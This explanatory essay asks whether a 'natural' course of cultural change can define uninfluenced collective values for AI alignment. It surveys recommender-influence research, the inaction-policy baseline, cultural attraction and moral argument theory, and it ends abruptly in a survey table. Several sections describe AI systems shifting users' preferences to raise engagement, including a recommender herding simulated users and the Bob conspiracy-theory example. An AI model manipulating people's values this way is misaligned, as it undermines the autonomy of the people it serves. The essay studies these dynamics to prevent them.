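# Whether "natural" cultural drift can define uninfluenced collective values

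## Collective values, cultural drift and the search for a baseline

Collective values are what a population holds to be good, right or permissible, as reflected in its norms, institutions and survey answers. They change over time, and many people and organisations try to change them. Judging whether a particular change is a society's own requires a baseline to compare it with. A common candidate is "natural" cultural change, the course values would have taken if nobody had interfered. The question has become a practical one for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, because these systems now talk with the same public whose values they should follow.

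### The feedback problem

Developers have begun to ask the public what it wants from AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) described a process for gathering public input and using it to train a language model. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sets of four possible replies to prompts on sensitive topics. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model that applied the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its systems should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and OpenAI revised the Model Spec to address some of the disagreements.

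Such an exercise measures public opinion at one date. Suppose people then use the system daily and it shifts their values a little. The next survey records the shifted values, the developer trains the next system on them, and that system scores well against a target that its predecessor helped to move. Großmann (2026) calls this "performative target shift" in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. In one of his examples, frequent interaction with AI systems might gradually make people more willing to accept AI agency. A system aligned to the new norm would then act more independently, with the public's apparent consent.

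Some evidence supports the middle step. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) found that a short conversation with a chatbot moved people's value priorities towards personal concerns, though the shift had almost disappeared by the next task. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found effects that lasted two weeks when the chatbot was instructed to shift moral judgements.

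*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how the loop can reinforce itself. One AI adviser and N − 1 people all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person takes noisy measurements, reports a belief to the adviser and receives a combined estimate. The group counts the same evidence twice because people treat the adviser's estimate as independent, although it already includes their own earlier beliefs, and the adviser then treats their strengthened beliefs as new evidence. Let λ₁ be the weight the adviser gives to each person's report and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the adviser's estimate, where 1 means full trust. Whenever (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ exceeds 1, the group locks in to a false answer. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 on both sides are enough. According to Qiu and colleagues, developers make a similar mistake when they treat data on human preferences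 as a source of truth that the AI model has not influenced.

In that model there is a true number, so an observer who knew it could say how far the group had strayed. Collective values come with no such agreed answer. Nor does it help to check whether an AI system still matches its users, as one can see from a model by three researchers at Google DeepMind. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give each user a personal assistant and let both of them change. Write V for the user's values, M for the assistant's record of them, and E for the values that would best suit current conditions. In the simplest case, with a single user:

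dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

The user learns from conditions at rate w, and the assistant pulls the user towards its record with strength α. The assistant updates that record at rate λ (a different quantity from the trust weights above). If conditions change at a steady speed v, the user's values eventually lag E by v(α + λ)/(λw). With the simulations' default settings, α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the lag is 40v. Without the assistant's pull (α = 0) it is 20v, so the assistant doubles the lag. The gap between user and assistant, however, settles at v/λ, or 10v, regardless of α. A developer who measured only that gap could not distinguish a harmless assistant from one that was holding its user back. Detecting the influence requires a comparison with the same user without an assistant's pull, which nobody can observe in a real society.

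### The appeal of a natural course

The simplest alternative would be to hold AI systems to the values people have now, but values ought to be able to change. Großmann notes that views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech that were common decades ago may no longer be acceptable, and a system faithful to them would have worked against that change. Judging a shift by the values people hold afterwards would be too permissive, because an influence strong enough to change people's values may also make them content with the change. A developer could instead decide which values are right, but OpenAI said it consulted the public because no single person or institution should decide this for everyone.

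A baseline of "how values would have changed naturally" seems to avoid all three difficulties, but it may not. It leaves room for change, does not rely on the verdict of people whom the system has already influenced, and appears to turn a moral dispute into a question of fact. However, such a natural course might not exist, and if it did, someone would still have to explain why a society should want to follow it. Inferring that something is good or legitimate because it is natural is an appeal to nature, which needs its own defence.

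### Preferences, norms and values

Defining a baseline also requires saying whether it is a baseline of preferences, values or norms. A preference is a ranking of options, as when people in OpenAI's survey placed one reply above another. Values are more general. Rahman and colleagues treat them as goals that hold across situations and whose importance is relative, so two people may both care about career and family but differ over which comes first. A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow, and a person can obey it without sharing the value behind it.

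*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are a poor foundation for alignment because people construct them out of reasons and values. It proposes that AI systems follow norms that the affected parties have negotiated for each system's social role. The distinction between preferences and values matters for baselines because a person's priorities in a particular decision can shift within minutes, while the broader ranking of values behind them usually takes years to change. Predicting what people would have chosen this afternoon is therefore different from predicting what they would have come to believe.

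### How culture changes

Working out how values would have changed requires an account of how values change. The most developed account comes from the study of cultural evolution, which took its modern mathematical form in the 1980s. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the field's central idea as treating cultural change as an evolutionary process, where culture means anything people learn from one another. That includes values and norms as well as skills and technology.

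The process starts with variation within a population, such as disagreement over whether it is wrong to lend money at interest. Copying errors and deliberate invention both produce this variation. The Cultural Evolution Society's *what is cultural evolution* points out that genetic mutation is undirected, whereas cultural innovation often has a goal. People then pick up variants through social learning, meaning any learning that other people influence. They learn from parents, other adults and peers, and culture changes faster when peers learn from each other than when children learn from their parents.

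*History as evolution* (Nunn, 2021) presents a simple model of why people copy others instead of working things out for themselves. A right choice earns β and a wrong one loses β. A person can find out which choice is right, which reduces their earnings by κ, or copy someone from the previous generation, which doesn't reduce them. In each generation, a shock occurs with probability Δ, after which either choice is equally likely to be right. Copiers persist if κ is greater than Δβ, and their share of the population settles at (κ − Δβ)/(κ(1 − Δ)). For example, if κ is half of β and Δ is one in five, three-quarters of people copy. Copying often benefits people. Cooks in many parts of Latin America boiled maize with limestone or ash, which prevents the deficiency disease pellagra, long before anyone knew that it did. Heavy dependence on other people is therefore an ordinary part of cultural change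 and not in itself a sign that something has gone wrong.

People are also selective about whom they copy. *Conformity in mate choice* defines conformist copying as adopting the majority's behaviour more often than random copying would produce. If 60% of a village holds some view, a newcomer who copies a villager at random has a 60% chance of acquiring it, and a conformist has a higher chance. Majorities therefore tend to grow, and neighbouring groups can stay different. Prestige-biased copying favours people of high standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) cites fieldwork in Fiji in which a person's reputation for success in one activity, such as growing yams, predicted whether others would ask their advice about another, such as fishing. However, experiments reviewed in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* found that some participants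 did not conform, and that participants copied prestigious people only when prestige was a reliable sign of success.

Selection is change that occurs because people are more likely to adopt or keep some variants than others. *The shortlist effect* distinguishes content-biased selection, where the variant itself has some appeal, from context-biased selection, where the advantage comes from something else, such as who already holds it. Neutral drift is change that occurs without either kind of advantage, only through chance in who copies whom. If a village of 100 is split evenly between two views and each member of the next generation copies a villager at random, the new split may well be 53 to 47 by chance alone.

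A rival school puts less weight on copying. It holds that people rebuild ideas from fragments and, in doing so, pull them towards forms that human minds find easy or compelling, a tendency called cultural attraction. For example, a cook with a general knowledge of Indian cooking can taste an unfamiliar dal and make something close to it without seeing the recipe.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how AI systems now generate new cultural variants, alter the networks through which people learn, and affect which traits spread. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, adds that language models and recommender algorithms are themselves products of culture and now filter and recombine the material they came from. This makes it harder to treat AI as an outside influence on an otherwise undisturbed process of cultural change.

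### Three uses of "drift"

Writers in this debate use "drift" in three different senses, which causes confusion. In population models, it means neutral drift. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* traces cultural drift back more than fifty years, to Binford, and *The Logic of Fashion Cycles* describes a neutral model in which fashions come and go because people copy each other at random. In everyday speech, drift is slow, unplanned change, whatever its causes. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) use roughly this sense in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* when they write of "AI-mediated cultural drift". Robin Hanson, in *Our Big Oops*, uses the word to mean cultural change that no longer serves survival.

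A population might slowly come to accept divorce because popular films portray it sympathetically. Most people would call this drift, but it is not neutral drift, because the films give one view an advantage. Whether it is drift in Hanson's sense depends on how the change affects the population's long-run survival. It is easy to confuse these meanings when arguing for a natural baseline. Neutral drift can fairly be called undirected, but it is not necessarily common. Drift in the everyday sense is common, but advertising, schooling or law may cause it, so evidence that values often change without a plan is not evidence that they change without influence.

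Even neutral drift involves influence, because everyone in the village of 100 got their view from somebody else. The model removes only the advantage of one view over another.

### Two senses of "uninfluenced"

In the absolute sense, uninfluenced values are free of every outside influence. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, use the example of a medieval French serf who comes to value obedience because the local lord punishes disobedience and because other serfs obey. To find the serf's uninfluenced values in this sense, we would have to remove the lord, the other serfs and the tales they told, and then ask what the serf cared about.

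In the relative sense, values are uninfluenced if they are free of one named influence while all others remain. The simulations by Tomašev and colleagues include a "free user", for whom α is zero. No assistant influences this user's values, but neighbours and changing conditions still do.

The relative sense is much less demanding, but the influence has to be named carefully. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the comparison group read fixed text that AI systems had written, so it was free of conversation with a chatbot but not of AI. Even a clearly defined relative baseline may be very hard to estimate. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that as AI tools describe a culture's present position more precisely, they forecast its path less well, because they increasingly act within the culture they describe.

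### Five views

Five views compete over what, if anything, natural value change could be:

- Natural change is whatever would have happened without the AI system in question.
- Human psychology draws values in certain directions, and change in those directions is natural.
- People hold a core of values that influence barely moves, and this core can serve as the baseline.
- No one has values free of influence, so there is no natural course to discover.
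- Change is natural when many influences compete to produce it and none of them dominates.

The view that starts from the AI system's absence uses the relative sense of "uninfluenced". Those who look to human psychology or to a core of values hope to find something that persists through all influences, which is closer to the absolute sense. Sceptics apply the absolute sense literally and find nothing that satisfies it. Defenders of competing influences abandon freedom from influence as a criterion and ask how many sources of influence there are and how evenly power is spread among them.

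Evidence that weakens one view may not affect another. If experiments showed that short conversations could permanently change people's deepest commitments, that would count against the idea of a stable core, but it would not be a problem for someone who only wants to know what would have happened without a particular chatbot. The views also differ over how much authority a baseline would have. Someone can believe that a natural course exists and can be estimated, yet deny that a society has any reason to follow it, because a population left alone might have developed cruel values.

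## The view that change without the AI system is the standard

"Uninfluenced" can be read in a relative sense, as uninfluenced by the AI system. The baseline is then how people's values would have changed without the system but with everything else in place. On this view, the system is responsible only for differences from that baseline. Defenders of the view can agree that parents, employers and newspapers shape everyone's values, and they don't have to answer philosophers who doubt that a self exists apart from such influences.

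### The case for a relative baseline

The usual way to measure a factor's effect is to compare what happens with and without it. A drug trial compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not, even though other things also influence the health of both groups. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a comparable randomised experiment, run before the 2018 US election, in which losing access to Facebook reduced people's news consumption and political polarisation and raised their reported well-being. Family, religion and television had shaped both the people who lost access and those who kept it, so the difference between the groups measured Facebook's contribution.

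The baseline also spares developers from deciding which values are good. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call writing down which user preferences are desirable an "unenviable task" and suggest that ranking people's political views may be unethical. A relative baseline also divides responsibility sensibly, because developers answer for their own systems and not for other influences such as television.

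Some comparison of this kind is needed because many AI systems have an incentive to change the people they serve. A system rewarded for satisfying people can give them what they want or make their wants easier to satisfy, and the reward alone does not distinguish the two. Researchers have therefore tried to define mathematically what "without the system" means.

### A random recommender as a stand-in

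An early definition came from work on recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or posts a person sees. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wanted to compare the changes a recommender causes with those that happen "naturally", so they had to define that word. Their ideal was a user who could see and take in all the available content and had full control over how their own preferences changed. No such user exists, so they instead used a recommender that picks items at random and called the changes under it "natural preference shifts".

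They tested the idea on simulated users. A user's preferences at time t are a vector u, an item is a vector x, and the user's engagement with the item is the product uᵀx. At each step the recommender offers a selection of items, and the user picks one, favouring those with higher engagement. The user's preferences then shift towards ones that would be more convenient given the items the user expects to see, though a pull towards the user's present preferences limits the shift. Preferences are expressed as angles, and every user starts near 130°. Users choose less randomly around 80° and 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement by leading them there.

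Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximise engagement over the whole interaction and a "myopic" one to maximise it at each step. They also trained penalised versions of both, which had to do well on three equally weighted measures: engagement judged by the user's current preferences, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have had under the random recommender. The table gives total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs.

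| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, unpenalised | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, unpenalised | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-run recommender produced the most engagement by gathering users into one narrow region. Judged by the preferences those users would have had under the random recommender, what they consumed scored −1.09. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% but raised that score to 4.57. A real company would not know how its users' preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the training with a model of the users learned from recorded interactions. The penalised system still did much better, with a sum of 15.52 against 3.36.

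These results show that a developer can hold a system close to a chosen baseline, at least in a simulation designed so that a long-run recommender could gain by shifting people. They are weaker evidence that the baseline is good, because the penalised systems did well on measures they were trained to improve. Carroll and colleagues treat natural shifts only as one example of "safe shifts", near which things should not go too badly, and accept that the penalty will fall on some harmless systems.

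A random recommender is also a poor substitute for no recommender. In the simulation, the preferences of users who saw random items drifted towards the region opposite the one favoured by the trained systems. Farquhar and colleagues simulated readers who become more interested in whatever they see, and found that even totally random recommendations caused some drift. Random selection also depends on what is available. If two-thirds of the videos on a platform promote one political party, then on average two-thirds of a random selection will too, and the "natural" course will reflect whoever uploaded the most.

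### Removing the motive

Farquhar and colleagues use a baseline to remove a system's incentive to change people, rather than to keep people near that baseline. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately, and give a person's political beliefs as a possible example. Their path-specific objective scores each action as if it had no effect on the delicate part. Let Z be the delicate state, a the action under consideration and ā a default action. An ordinary system maximises the reward from a together with the Z that a would bring about. Under the path-specific objective, it maximises the reward from a together with the Z that ā would have brought about. They call this the "natural" distribution of Z. The system therefore gains nothing by changing anyone's beliefs.

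They suggest estimating that distribution by simulating a trustworthy default policy, applying a rule for how the delicate state usually evolves, or holding the state at its present value. All three methods slowed the drift in the simulated readers' preferences without much loss of accuracy, and simulating a default policy did slightly better than the others.

In a toy example of the objective, an agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. The long path earns 1 and the short path, if clear, earns 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. An agent with the path-specific objective gets no credit for clearing the path, so it takes the long one. But if the person falls into the river for some other reason, the same agent takes the short path and earns 10. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as useful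 flexibility, and often it would be, but it also means the agent can benefit when someone else pushes the person, even though it has no incentive to do so itself.

A system can still influence people after its incentive to do so is removed. For example, a news recommender with no incentive to change its readers' politics may still radicalise them if the stories they find most interesting also happen to be radicalising. The method is safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that. Experiments also can't determine the size of the relevant effects when these extend over more than one step, so estimating them requires a simulation or further assumptions.

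### The inaction policy

A more general definition replaces the random recommender with a system that does nothing. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that any claim that an AI system influenced a person needs a baseline. They use the inaction policy, π_noop, under which the system takes a "no operation" action at every step.

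They write θ for a person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Over H steps the person passes through a sequence of states θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1}. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over such sequences under the inaction policy:

P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

A policy π influences the person if it leads to a different distribution of cognitive states than would have occurred without the system. This definition covers accidental side effects as well as deliberate manipulation, so it is broader than what Farquhar and colleagues set out to remove. One of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues consider forbids all influence. The system may please the person as much as it can, provided that the distribution stays exactly as it would have been without the system. In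 most of their examples, the only optimal policy under this objective is to do nothing.

Kanwal and Tran relax this into a budget. They compare a person's expected state under the AI's policy π with the expected state under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀])

Here d is some measure of distance. The total of Δ(t) over the whole period must not exceed a budget B, which caps how far the system can move someone, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a limit δ_max, which is meant to prevent sudden shifts. A person who talks with an assistant every day for a year could then change because of it, within these limits.

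Comparing expected states can miss influence. Suppose a person would be at 5 on a ten-point political scale without the system, and the system moves them to 2 or 8 with equal probability. Their expected position is still 5, so the measured divergence is zero, even though the system is certain to move them three points. The definition used by Carroll and colleagues would count this as influence because it compares whole distributions.

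### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the inaction policy with a man called Bob. An AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown the theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates being shown them at +100. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

A system might try to maximize the sum of the scores Bob gives at each moment. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every one of H steps, it collects −100 once and +100 on each later step. Its total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so converting him yields a net gain when H is three or more. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained for long-run engagement have roughly this objective.

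Their *Natural Shifts* objective uses the baseline to avoid the problem. The system chooses its policy to maximise the expected value of

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

where R_θ is the score that a person in state θ would give to an action a_t that takes the world from s_t to s_{t+1}. In words, every version of the person who might have existed without the system judges each action, and the system weights each verdict by how probable that version was. Without the system, Bob would certainly have stayed in his natural state. Each showing therefore scores −100, the enthusiasm of the converted Bob counts for nothing, and the system leaves him alone.

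In this example, the AI system is the only thing that could have changed Bob. The following extension, which is not in the paper, adds a television channel. With the AI off, the channel leaves Bob influenced with probability 0.7 at any given step. Showing him conspiracy theories now scores

0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 100 = +40

If both versions of Bob score doing nothing at 0, the system should show him the conspiracy theories. Only a third party's behaviour has changed, while the content and both versions of Bob are the same. If the channel influences Bob with probability p, showing him the theories scores 200p − 100, which is positive whenever p is above one half.

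Scoring doing nothing as 0 is a simplification, but the result does not depend on it. Carroll and colleagues give a second example, which they describe as mathematically identical. In it, an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman called Diana to exercise, and doing nothing scores 10 in the natural state and −100 in the influenced one. With those numbers, leaving Bob alone would score 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−100) = −67, so the case for showing him conspiracy theories would be stronger, and it would hold whenever p exceeded about 0.35.

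The baseline therefore includes the effects of other influencers, which makes it a poor way to identify the values that are Bob's own. The calculation would be the same whether the 0.7 came from a propaganda channel or from years of careful reading. A relative baseline is reasonable for deciding whom to blame for Bob's views, because the developer did not run the television channel and should not have to answer for it.

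Forbidding influence outright does not solve this. Under that rule, the AI could not show Bob conspiracy theories, because that would raise his chance of being influenced from 0.7 to 1. It also could not help him see through the channel, because that would lower that chance. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline helps to limit manipulation but is not enough where people's existing course reflects structural harm, such as discrimination, addiction or violence.

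The baseline could exclude the television channel as well as the AI system. But then someone has to decide which other influences to exclude. Bob's friends may have talked him into his views, and his school may have failed to teach him how to check a source. If enough influences are excluded, the relative baseline becomes the absolute one. Otherwise, someone has to judge which influences are legitimate, which is the kind of judgement the baseline was meant to avoid.

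Whether a change in someone's preferences is acceptable usually depends on how it came about. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, and argue that people have preferences about how their preferences form. Someone might welcome a change of mind that came from learning but resent the same change if it came from subliminal messages. A measure based only on distance from the baseline would give the same influence score to two AI systems that moved Bob equally far, one with evidence and the other with tricks.

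### Doing nothing is hard to define

Carroll and colleagues admit in the 2024 paper that it is difficult to say what the inaction policy would be in practice. They defend the concept as a tool for theoretical analysis, and advise more caution about influence where the policy is especially hard to specify. In their clickbait example, "doing nothing" means running a different algorithm, which recommends news based on users' votes, and they call this choice of default somewhat arbitrary.

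Inaction has even more possible meanings for a chatbot. It could mean that the chatbot refuses to answer a particular question, that the company switches it off today, or that nobody ever built it. A student who gets no answer might ask a teacher, search the web or give up, and each would affect the student's beliefs differently. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline policy open for this reason. They say that minimal intervention may be the right comparison in some settings, but that in education it may be a human tutor. That is sensible, but a human tutor also shapes a student's values, so this kind of baseline describes an accepted influence rather than the absence of influence.

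The baseline also needs a starting date. The Natural Shifts objective protects Bob if the system plans once, from his natural state. Carroll and colleagues show that it no longer protects him if the system replans at every step and he has already become a conspiracy theorist. Without the system he would recover by the next step, but he is influenced now, so showing him one more conspiracy theory scores +100. That keeps him influenced, and the next plan starts from the same state.

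The feedback problem can return in the same way. If a company measures each new version of an assistant against the values people hold on the day of its release, each version could stay within the budget Kanwal and Tran propose while the series as a whole changed people's values by any amount. Fixing the starting date before the first version would prevent this, but the estimate of how values would have changed without the assistant gets less reliable every year.

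### Improvement beyond the natural course

Some AI systems exist to influence people. A therapy chatbot fails if its users think exactly as they would have without it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that adopting the Natural Shifts objective means giving up on helping people improve beyond their natural course. Diana's case, for example, has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, so under this objective the trainer should leave her on the couch, just as the other system should leave Bob alone. Many people would want protection from the conspiracy theories but would welcome the exercise, and a rule based only on that structure can't treat the two cases differently.

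The Natural Shifts objective can also push people away from the course they would have taken without the system. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has always wanted to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. Without the system, he keeps the ambition and never acts on it. His natural self, the person he would be without the system, wants him to write poetry, so the best policy under the objective is to talk him into it. He then becomes a poet who hates being one and scores every further step at −10.

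As an alternative, Carroll and colleagues propose *unambiguous desirability*. A policy meets this standard if every version of the person that the system could bring about would rate the policy at least as highly as inaction. In one of their examples, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The present Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that either career is better than remaining stuck, so the AI may encourage one of the careers. Inaction still sets the minimum standard for outcomes, but it no longer determines the values used to judge them.

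This deals with part of the television problem. The natural Bob remains possible however persuasive the channel is, so his −100 is enough to rule out the conspiracy theories. But the influenced Bob would also veto any attempt to change his mind. The more the versions of a person disagree, the fewer policies they all accept, and in Bob's case they accept only inaction. A system that followed this rule would rarely do harm by anyone's standards, but it would often be of little use.

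### From one person to a society

Carroll and colleagues think their model could easily be adapted to societies, with θ standing for a group's combined preferences. In the television example, the 0.7 expresses uncertainty about which Bob would have existed, but for a society it could be the share of the population that the channel would have won over. The sum is still +40, but 30% of people would object strongly to what the system does, and the majority's enthusiasm would outweigh their objection. Adding up the scores also assumes that one person's −100 is comparable with another's +100. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons, both between people and between one person's earlier and later selves.

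A society's baseline can also include much larger influences. In a country where the government controls broadcasting and schools, the government largely chooses how values would change without AI. Under this standard, an AI system that gave citizens independent news would count as an outside influence, but one that repeated the official line would not.

Change without the system is also harder to estimate when many people use it. The people who left Facebook before the 2018 election still lived among its users, and politicians and journalists still worked with those users in mind. The experiment therefore estimated the effect of one person leaving, which may differ greatly from the effect of a whole country being without Facebook. Kanwal and Tran observe that people's preferences evolve together through shared surroundings and social feedback. A proper comparison would need a whole, closely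 matched society without the system. For a technology that more than a billion people use, such a society may not exist, and researchers then have to rely on models, such as the simulated users without an assistant in the work of Tomašev and colleagues.

It also matters whether the baseline removes one AI system or all of them. Suppose ten companies offer similar assistants that nudge users towards the same view, and anyone who lost one assistant would switch to another. Removing any single assistant would change almost nothing. Each company could truthfully report that values would have moved in the same way without its product, although the ten products together caused the shift. Removing all ten would reveal the effect, but no company can run that comparison on its own, and the result would not show how much responsibility each company bears for the shift.

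## The view that human psychology gives values a natural direction

A baseline that removes only the AI system still includes the influence of Bob's television channel. Another way to define a society's natural course is by the similarities in what human minds find memorable, disgusting or fair. If these similarities keep reshaping what people learn, norms should move towards certain forms regardless of which preacher, government or company is broadcasting. A researcher could then predict the society's natural course without knowing who had influenced it.

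### How cultural attraction works

The anthropologist Dan Sperber's theory of cultural attraction offers a mechanism for such a pull. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) argue that when people rebuild an idea instead of copying it, many of them change it in the same way. Children hear "red" used for many shades, but their colour vision is so similar that they settle on much the same typical red. When these changes lean in one direction, versions of an idea converge on particular forms, called attractors. An idea can therefore stay stable for centuries even if nobody copies it accurately.

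Selection among faithful copies works differently. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, contrast baby names with the story of Cinderella. Parents choose from existing names and pass them on unchanged, so a name spreads if many parents choose it. Storytellers don't repeat Cinderella word for word, but they keep the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother, perhaps because these are easy to remember. Selection also requires variety. If a whole village holds the same norm, selection can't change it, but learners still could by all altering it in the same direction.

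Claidière and colleagues illustrate the difference with two pronunciations of "data" in an imaginary English-speaking community. Each use of "dar-ta" leads to 5 more uses of "dar-ta" and 4 of "day-ta". Each use of "day-ta" leads to 5 more of "day-ta" but only 0.1 of "dar-ta", because "day-ta" fits English sound patterns better. Both pronunciations produce more of themselves at the same rate, so selection alone would leave their shares unchanged. But "day-ta" rises from about 0.1% of uses to 86% within 40 steps.

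The final split does not depend on the initial one. If r is the ratio of "day-ta" to "dar-ta", it stops changing when

r = (4 + 5r) / (5 + 0.1r)

which gives r² = 40, or about 6.3 to 1. Defenders of a natural course need this property, because it means that a brief campaign for "dar-ta" would have no lasting effect. A permanent campaign would have one, however. Suppose (this is not in the paper) that a broadcaster kept up enough pressure to raise the 0.1 to 4. The final split would then be even. Attraction can erase past interference without being immune to interference that continues.

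### Disgust and table manners

The best-known application to norms concerns sixteenth-century etiquette. In *On the Genealogy of Norms*, Nichols (2002) proposed that emotion affects which norms survive. People remember emotionally charged information better, so more people should remember a rule against a disgusting act, and therefore enforce and teach it.

*When does psychology drive culture?* (Morin, 2011) describes Nichols's test, which used rules from *On Good Manners for Boys*, a popular guide by the scholar Erasmus. One group of coders used a checklist to judge whether each rule forbade something that provokes "core disgust", a form of disgust that many psychologists consider similar across cultures. A separate group judged whether the rule still belonged to the etiquette they knew. Most of the rules against disgusting acts had survived, while most of the others had not. Nichols thought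 that Europeans' sense of disgust had stayed the same and manners had changed to fit it, whereas the sociologist Norbert Elias had explained cleaner manners by saying that Europeans became easier to disgust.

The study cannot entirely rule out Elias's explanation. All the coders were modern, and if growing up with the surviving rules taught them what to find disgusting, the same pattern would appear. The checklist only reduces this problem.

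Morin also doubts that psychology drives culture equally everywhere. He expects it to matter most when a tradition passes through many people, each of whom reaches only a few others. Children's games of contamination, such as "cooties" in the United States, are one example. A primary school replaces all its pupils in about six years, so a game that lasts sixty years has to appeal to ten complete sets of children, with little help from adults. Only features that children find compelling are likely to survive. By contrast, if Nichols had tested students a few years after Erasmus's book appeared, Erasmus's fame might have hidden any effect of disgust.

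Broadcasting can also overcome a psychological advantage. The Kwaio of Malaita, in the Solomon Islands, believed for perhaps two thousand years in ancestral spirits that watch people and punish misconduct. Morin argues that these spirits suit the human habit of looking for hidden agents at least as well as the Christian God does, and that belief in them involves no puzzling doctrines such as the Trinity. Most islanders still became Christians, because missionaries had institutions, books and large audiences. A television network or a widely used chatbot also reaches millions of people directly, so on Morin's account universal psychology should matter less there than in a playground.

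### Moral argument theory

In *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* (Morin, 2016), argumentation is one of the mental mechanisms on which cultural transmission relies. Moral argument theory, which Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling proposed in 2015, turns that idea into numerical predictions. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, divide moral arguments into two types. "Individualizing" arguments appeal to harm, fairness or liberty. "Binding" arguments appeal to loyalty, authority or purity. The theory rests on three assumptions:

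- Individualizing arguments can persuade almost anyone, but binding arguments persuade only moral conservatives.
- People sometimes hear an argument for another view and change their minds.
- Only certain arguments can credibly support a given opinion, so on most issues one side has more individualizing arguments available. That side has the "argument advantage".

The model simplifies people into liberals, who make up a share q of the population, and conservatives. Let l and c be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion, and p its share in the whole population. In each time step a person hears an argument for someone else's opinion with probability d. If the two opinions differ, a receptive listener switches with probability s. The size of the advantage, a, lies between 0 and 1, and it makes liberals less likely to abandon the advantaged opinion. The changes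 in each step are:

change in l = ds[(1 − l)p − (1 − a)l(1 − p)]

change in c = dsq(l − c)

If both groups start evenly split, the advantaged opinion gains a × ds/4 among liberals in the first step and nothing among conservatives. Conservatives adopt it later, because they increasingly meet liberals who hold it. As long as there are some liberals and some initial support, the process ends only when everyone holds the advantaged opinion. The size of the advantage affects only how quickly that happens.

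Researchers measure the advantage by asking people which arguments could support each side of an issue, including the side they reject. In *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) give an example with four kinds of argument: harm, violence, fairness and liberty. If a participant thinks fairness and harm support "yes" and liberty supports "no", the advantage of "yes" is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. Averaging over participants gives a score between −1 and 1. Liberals and conservatives largely agree on these scores (correlation 0.92), so the scores don't just reflect which side people are on.

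### What the surveys found

In an early test using 44 years of US polling, opinions with better support from harm and fairness arguments became more popular among both liberals and conservatives, and those with a larger advantage in such support spread faster. Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues use this pattern in *Trends in public opinion explained by the moral psychology* to explain why American opinion changed greatly on gay rights but barely on abortion.

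The 2025 study extended the test to 33 issues and 94 societies, using international surveys that began in the 1980s. A new sample of 965 people in the United States and Greece rated the arguments, and the two countries' scores agreed almost perfectly. The table lists the study's results alongside two American ones, from Eriksson and colleagues and from *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (2023). Each correlation is between argument advantage and the speed and direction of opinion change.

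| Data | Issues | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US election surveys | 27 | 0.61 | 0.30 to 0.80 |
| US moral policies | 35 | 0.79 | 0.62 to 0.89 |
| World and European Values Surveys, 50 societies (preregistered) | 10 | 0.87 | 0.53 to 0.97 |
| International Social Survey Programme, 14 societies (preregistered) | 15 | 0.54 | 0.04 to 0.83 |
| All available international data | 33 | 0.63 | 0.36 to 0.83 |

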